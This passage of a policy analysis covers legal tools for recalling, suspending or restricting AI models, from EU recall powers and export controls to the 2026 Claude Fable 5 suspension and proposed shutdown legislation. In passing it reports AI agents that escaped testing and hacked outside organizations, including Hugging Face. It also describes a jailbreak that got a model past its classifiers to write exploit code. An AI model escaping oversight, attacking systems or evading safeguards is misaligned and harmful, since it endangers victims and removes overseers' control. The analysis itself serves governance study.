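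On September 11, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article in the German trade press, reported that the Commission had not mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents before. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing, since Article 93 concerns models a provider puts on the market, and a model still in the laboratory may not be on the market yet. By early December the Commission had not announced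 any request to recall a model.

Article 93 could work well against a hosted model. The provider would cut off European customers and tell its cloud partners to do the same.

Recalling a model may not remove copies of its published weights that are already in use. *Article 3* of the act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the recall of an AI *system* as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, or to take it out of service or disable it. The act has no matching definition for a model. If the Commission applied the same wording to models, a provider could probably comply by deleting its download pages, publishing a notice and writing to the companies it knew were using the weights. It would not matter much that thousands of copies were still running, because the definition depends on the measure's aim.

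Article 93 also applies only to providers. Suppose the Commission asked Moonshot to recall Kimi K3. Moonshot could take the model off its service and delete its download page, and the Commission could fine it if it refused, although collecting from a company in China might be hard. But suppose a European firm had downloaded K3 and trained it a little further. Because the firm had used far less than a third of the original computation, its copy would legally be the same model and the firm would not be a provider, so the recall would not apply to the firm.

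### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models, using a law against unfair and deceptive business practices that is much older than AI. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about face recognition and kept photos from accounts they had deactivated. Everalbum had also used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them, and to confirm under oath that it had done so.

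The FTC did the same in 2022 to the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In December 2023 it went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

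In these orders the FTC identified a model by the data used to train it, not by a hash or a computation threshold, and a model counted even if that data was only part of its training. This definition is hard to evade by rounding the model's weights or retraining it, since a compressed copy of a face-recognition model still comes from the same photos. Whether it covers a distilled student is less clear, but the student learned from a model trained on the photos, so the FTC would have a good argument that it does.

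This approach depends on the company knowing which data it used to train each model and on its holding the copies. Everalbum had that knowledge, and it held the copies because it sold a service rather than publishing its weights. The FTC had little way to check every backup drive, but the company's managers risked prosecution if they swore falsely.

### Export lists that leave out published weights

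Export controls come close to a license for the model itself, because a government lists the items that nobody may send abroad without permission. The United States added AI weights to its list in January 2025. Entry 4E091 of the Commerce Control List covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only until the developer published them, and publishing them did not require a license.

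In the rule, the Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks". It also exempted any private model less capable than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. Each better open-weight release would therefore have shortened the list of controlled models. For private models built from published weights, the department exempted additional training of up to 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher. That is much lower than the European limit of a third.

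The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had put in a lower tier. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. Under the export law, officials must consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. Controls on published weights would do little to limit their spread, because foreign buyers can get the weights without a license.

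China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft applies to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one of the draft's aims was to prevent misuse.

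The two exemptions may treat unreleased models differently. The American entry let developers publish any model. The Chinese draft exempts what is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might still need permission for the first release. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final rules require a license before publication, Chinese officials will be able to stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but not K3, which is already public.

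## Licensing the deployment: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

China's draft export list covers technology that leaves the country. Inside China, companies already need government approval to offer AI to the public. The approval applies to the service rather than to the developer or the model file. The United States has no such approval system, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's hosted models by treating their use as an export.

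### Registering public AI services in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. An early draft required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). In practice, this includes most chatbots open to the public.

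To offer its own model, a company files it with the national regulator. If the company's app only calls a model that has already been filed, the company registers with the regulator's local office. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps or functions had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 services and 46 apps followed in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more services and 49 more apps in March and April.

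The review focuses on the service's output. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the state. A model could pass all these tests and still be very good at hacking.

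The regulator can warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked. In July 2026 it said that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Most of those products cannot have been on either list, since the two together held about 1,400 entries at the end of April.

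The measures don't apply to anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company can train a model, or use one internally, without registering. If a developer has published its model's weights, a suspension order closes its chatbot but doesn't stop the copies people run themselves. Some registered services also run without a server. Merits & Tree reported that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings. A phone maker could probably disable one of these with a software update, but only on phones that receive it.

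### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests as a margin for error.

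Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. They used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

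At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in which he wrote that the company needed a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance. He did not explain why the requirement was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

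Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world. Its other models stayed available.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5 but covered every "foreign person", which includes anyone, anywhere, who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. It therefore applied to a French bank, a British student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show citizenship, and one business account may serve thousands of people whom Anthropic cannot identify. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by cutting off access for everyone.

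Officials may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that they did, and that they used export controls to do it. It cited an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was hardened, a reason that has little to do with users' nationality.

A developer that checked its users' nationality could comply with a similar order without cutting off Americans, but every user would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need these checks.

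### The two accounts

The government's case came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. As Rozenshtein (2026) summarized it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. By this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

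Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written that night. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

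Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If these results are right, shutting down Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. The Commerce Department had accepted similar reasoning in its January 2025 rule on model weights.

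Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Anthropic didn't mention the exploit code in its June 12 statement and described it only on June 30. The department declined to comment on the letter. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't show that officials invented the danger, but without published evidence, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

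### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Until then, the order had formally barred some of the people best placed to repair the model from working with it. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and did not mention Fable 5.

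The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answers the requests it blocks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

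Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks. On the day of the partial return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. According to DW, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. By July, two leading developers were clearing releases with Washington, although no statute required it.

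### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get licenses before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

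In the letter, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the rule an odd choice for an order covering every country, since Lutnick didn't identify any military intelligence use that the models had enabled.

Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what counts as releasing a model. An employee who handles the weights probably receives controlled technology, while an ordinary user of a hosted model receives only its answers. In a 2016 rule, the department said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners'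 remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use.

The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The *Review* compared this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A programmer can laboriously work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another theory, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build a regulated item, such as hacking software. That would justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole.

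The department's position was therefore strongest regarding Anthropic's foreign employees and weakest regarding the millions of people who only used the service. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court much less to decide.

### Why the shutdown worked

The letter went only to Anthropic, and everyone else lost access because Anthropic acted on it. The weights were with Anthropic and, at most, a few large cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5, and Anthropic had to restore the service on their platforms separately. All four are American companies that a court could punish and that depend on the government's goodwill. Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to go public, called the order disproportionate but obeyed it the same night.

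Suspending Fable 5 did not require finding users or searching their computers. A similar order to Moonshot about Kimi K3 would have left every downloaded copy running. Even with Fable 5, customers kept the answers they had received in the three days before the order, and anyone who had been collecting them to train another model could continue training.

Published weights would also have been legally safer from this kind of order, because the export regulations do not apply to software or technology that its owner has published. The *Review* suggested that even Anthropic might have invoked a related exception for widely disseminated software. A developer that put its weights online would have a much stronger claim. American export law can therefore be used to shut down a model that its developer still controls, but it is of little use once the weights have been published.

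### What it cost

The NRC also closed Peach Bottom with immediate effect, but it published its reasons, and a reactor's owner can demand a hearing. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick explained how to apply for a license but gave no reasons and offered no hearing. The 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual federal requirements for hearings and court review.

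Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade him to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A company can't prepare for a rule if those questions have no answers. The NRC left a similar gap when it closed Peach Bottom without written restart criteria.

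Customers had no warning. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access overnight along with everyone else. Just Security noted that a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier had required American agencies to ensure that no supplier could switch off AI that the armed forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The suspension would have given hospitals and banks that had built Fable 5 into their work a reason to keep a second supplier.

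Another remedy is to run a model that nobody else can switch off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to consider open models that they can own, or to avoid the newest models. It is unclear how many followed this advice. If enough did, each shutdown of a hosted model would make the next one less effective, because more of the world's AI would run on copies that the government can't reach. A regulator with published standards and a predictable process would give customers less reason to leave hosted models.

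### The House shutdown bill

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

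The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers systems that a company offers through a hosted service or something similar, if their training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices and they earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

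The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These rights of appeal are more than Anthropic got in June, though the first appeal would still go to the official who gave the order.

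The bill might not have allowed the Fable 5 order. Before issuing an order, the secretary must find that an incident has already happened, such as unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, or a system that resists being shut down. Researchers finding a jailbreak would probably not qualify, and the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The sponsors presented it as a response to both the Fable 5 case and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. It fits the Hugging Face case better, although OpenAI might argue that the testing exclusion covers a model that escaped from a test.

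A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill because it offers no hosted service. A company that ran someone else's published model for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough from that service. The secretary could change the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available. However, the bill contains nothing on how to shut down a downloaded copy. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

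### A power to block deployment

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. His June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the most capable models to airplanes, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a deployment that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted the power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favoritism.

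Anthropic (2026) set out options for such a power in a framework published the same month. A government agency could act when a developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or given an evaluator too little time or access. It could also act when an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying new models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. Under the stricter options, the agency would have to ask a court for these remedies and could not rely on its own judgment of the risk. A temporary emergency order would expire unless a court upheld it.

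If those limits had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have acted on the Amazon report alone. It would have needed a formal assessment finding Fable 5 dangerous as deployed, and CAISI's favorable view of the safeguards suggests that it might not have got one. This requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could also delay justified ones. An agency that learned of a serious danger from a rival company or an intelligence service would have to wait for an evaluator to agree. Anthropic has an interest in how strict the requirement is, and it acknowledged that the right design was open to debate.

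According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a weaker check, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Senate drafts, by contrast, would let the government block a release.

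## Reaching spread copies through hosts, cloud providers and users

A power to block or reverse a deployment works through the company that runs the model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and offered it as a hosted model until July 27, when it published the weights. No American regulator could have ordered Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to delay the release. American officials who wanted K3 out of use in the United States had to regulate the sites that store the weights, the companies that run them for customers, the suppliers of chips, or the people with copies.

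### What officials considered

Some officials had tried for a year or more to keep Chinese models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* listed their attempts, all of which colleagues had blocked for fear of stifling innovation. K3 revived the effort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

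| Measure | Who would have to obey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Anyone sending them American goods, software or technology | Considered in 2025 and threatened again in July 2026; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that run Chinese models | Dropped |
| Supply-chain rules | Potentially anyone selling products that contain the models | Draft circulated in summer 2025, then dropped |
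| Security advisory | Nobody, though cautious companies would take the hint | Dropped in 2025; agencies published one on distillation in September 2026 |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and their suppliers | In bills before Congress in October 2026 |
| Financial sanctions | Anyone under American law who deals with the developer | Threatened in July 2026 |

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, whereas a download of K3 travels the other way. A designation therefore doesn't quite cut off American access to a developer's models, although Axios described it as effectively doing so. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face, an American company, ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. A listing might still deter companies from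 using a model, because their lawyers would rather not test the limits of the rules.

A listing does more to hinder a developer's next model, because it makes chips harder to get. An interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off on listing them, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July 2026, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and others were getting advanced American chips, and an official called the talks about listing Moonshot preliminary.

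Sanctions would stop Americans from paying Moonshot, but they can download its weights without paying. The 1977 law behind most American sanctions also bars the president from using it to block imports of "information or informational materials". A court might well decide that published weights fall into that category.

Supply-chain rules could go further. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, and to stop the company from sending updates to American customers. People who kept using the program faced no penalty. The department could be lenient with them because an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates, whereas K3 needs nothing further from Moonshot to keep working.

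Procurement bans have advanced the most. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defense bill would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten named developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The prohibition would also cover derivatives produced by further training, distillation, compression or merging, if "substantially derived" from a listed developer's model. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted in mid-October that neither measure was law and that Chinese models were still generally legal to use.

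The Pentagon needs the new wording because its existing ban applies to contracts. It may not sign contracts with companies on the administration's list of Chinese military companies, to which the administration added Alibaba in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). A soldier or contractor who downloads one of Alibaba's free models does not sign a contract with the company.

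The government can enforce a procurement ban because it is the customer. It can ask a supplier which model a product uses, refuse to pay, and sue if the answer is false. It doesn't have this leverage over everyone else, but a software company that wants both federal and private customers may drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions.

### The industry's letters

Much of the American AI industry opposed a general ban. On July 22 the Little Tech Association published a letter from 179 startups, and two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By July 28 the second letter had 133 signers, including OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). The larger companies feared that a ban would set a precedent for restricting American open-weight models and objected to treating lawful distillation as theft.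 The startups' letter reported that nearly half of the startup products surveyed ran directly on Chinese open-weight models and warned that many of the companies would fail without them.

These companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model and Microsoft rents out the machines. The figure for startups also comes from a group that lobbies for them. But even if the true figure is half as large, a sudden ban would break many products whose makers have done nothing wrong.

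Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that he wanted export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. But an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that, in general, the leading developers or their allies proposed an idea for banning open-weight models every three to five months.

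### Download platforms

Hugging Face is the easiest place to start, because most people look there first and an American court can punish the company. The company now has little legal reason to remove K3. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects American websites from most civil suits over what their users upload. Copyright law lets an owner demand that a site take a file down, but Moonshot wants K3 to be available. In the European Union, a host can become liable if it knows it is storing illegal content and does not act promptly, but a legislature would first have to make K3 illegal.

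Export law does not fill the gap. The Commerce Department has long counted putting software online for foreigners to download as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But its rules do not apply to software that the owner has already published. The control list has also had no entry for model weights since November 19, 2026, because the department formally deleted the one it had said in May 2025 it would rescind.

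If Congress gave a regulator the power to order K3's removal, Hugging Face could find exact copies by their hashes within minutes. Finding compressed and retrained versions would take longer, and it would miss some. The order would not bind Alibaba's ModelScope, a similar site in China. Earlier removals by platforms also left many copies elsewhere.

Large models are somewhat harder to spread than small ones, which helps the regulator. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). They fit on a single two-terabyte drive, but sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours, so a volunteer with that connection could share at most seven copies a day. A torrent needs many volunteers willing to keep 1.56 terabytes on their disks for others to download.

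### Cloud providers

Cloud companies can make K3 available in two ways. A company can run K3 itself and sell the answers, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, or it can rent out machines on which customers load whatever model they like. A regulator would have a much easier time with the first, because a company has to advertise the model to sell it, and an inspector could compile a list of such companies in an afternoon.

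The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No company can honestly guarantee the security of any large model, American or Chinese, because researchers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Most hosts would probably have stopped offering the models, so the order would in practice have been a ban.

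It would also have removed one of the few places where anyone watches how people use a published model. A host that runs K3 for customers has the same control over requests and accounts as the developer of a hosted model. If the host drops K3, some customers will move to another model, and the rest will run K3 on rented machines or use a foreign host, where a regulator would know less about them than before.

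A regulator could license companies to host models above some level of ability, on condition that they check who their customers are, keep the safeguards on and report serious misuse. If a company broke these conditions, the regulator could revoke its license, and everyone using a published model such as K3 through that host would lose access, just as customers do when a developer withdraws a model that only it hosts. Licensing would allow continuing oversight of a published model, which its developer can no longer provide, but only for customers who choose to use a licensed host.

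Customers who rent the machines themselves are harder to supervise. The cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and how much data moves, but none of that identifies the model. The company could search customers' disks for files with known hashes, but a customer could defeat the search by encrypting the file. No general American law requires cloud companies to find out which models their customers run. A law could require this for customers using more than a certain number of chips, set according to how much hardware a model needs.

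### How much hardware a trillion-weight model needs

To run a model, a computer needs access to all of its weights, ideally in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. The largest open-weight models are too big to fit in the memory of even ten chips.

| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion weights | 630 gigabytes | At least four Nvidia H200 chips |
| Kimi K2.5, compressed to 1.8 bits per weight | About 240 gigabytes | One 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory |
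| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1.56 terabytes | 64 or more AI chips, as Moonshot recommends |
| Kimi K3, further compressed | 929 gigabytes | A server with about a terabyte of memory |

The K2.5 figures come from a setup guide quoted by KolmogorovComp, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Four H200s together hold 564 gigabytes, so fitting all of K2.5 in fast memory would take a fifth. According to the guide, the compressed version generates about ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

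Compression helps less with K3 because Moonshot already stores its weights at about four bits each. The compressed version in GrEarl's *Kimi K3 GGUF* is only 40 percent smaller than the original, and GrEarl did not own enough hardware to run it.

Some people can still run K3 at home because it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Moonshot divided much of the network into 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them, plus some shared ones. The other weights can stay in slower, cheaper memory until they are needed. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist's server that ran K3 at 3.11 tokens a second with two gaming cards of a type released in 2020.

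At that speed, an answer of 1,000 words takes about seven minutes. That may be fast enough for someone with one dangerous question, but it is far too slow for a large automated attack. Hugging Face analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events after the OpenAI agents broke in. If each event had taken an attacker 500 tokens, the hobbyist's server would have needed a month to generate the tokens, giving the victim ample time to notice.

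An attacker who wants to work fast needs closer to the 64 chips Moonshot recommends. If an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, rents for about $2.50 an hour, 64 cost $160 an hour, or around $115,000 a month. A criminal gang could afford that for a few days and a government indefinitely. Either would be one of thousands of customers with bills that size.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

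Export controls on chips are the main American restriction on who can run large models. At first they covered shipments but not rentals. A company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips even at a subsidiary elsewhere, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau held that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, so a Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

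A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. An operator that later starts supplying such companies also needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

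The bureau justified the rule by citing the danger of Chinese companies "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold suits training much better than running. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the precision of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across all the data centers that an operator has linked together.

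Sixty-four H100s come to about one million units, a twelfth of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore run K3 on the recommended hardware in a foreign data center, with room for ten more copies, without the operator needing a license under this provision. But the rule is a serious obstacle to serving millions of customers or training K3's successor.

The rule also depends on who the customer is, whatever model they run. A German company, an American student or a criminal gang in a country outside the embargoed group can rent chips and run K3 without falling under it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The chokepoint here is the supply of computing power to Chinese developers, so the rule affects future models more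 than existing copies.

Enforcement depends on data centers finding out who owns their customers, and a determined buyer can set up a new company under another name. The department can put intermediaries it distrusts on the Entity List. Days after the rule took effect, it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. The department can do much less about chips that people already own, like the hobbyist's two gaming cards. Some researchers want to design hardware so that weights run only on approved chips.

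### People who hold a copy

Measures aimed at hosts and chip suppliers still leave individuals with copies of the weights. Legislators can make it a crime to possess a copy, as they do with some drugs, weapons and images.

Britain has done the most work on such an offense for AI, and has kept it narrow. The government introduced its Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and the House of Commons passed it that June. The bill would make it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorized testers, such as AI developers and child protection charities, check whether models can produce such images without committing a crime.

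The wording avoids most of the difficulties of defining a model. Prosecutors have to show what somebody made or adapted a generator to do, but not which model it descends from or how much computation went into altering it. A small add-on trained to produce abusive images falls within the definition, while a general image model does not, even if a skilled user could get such images out of it.

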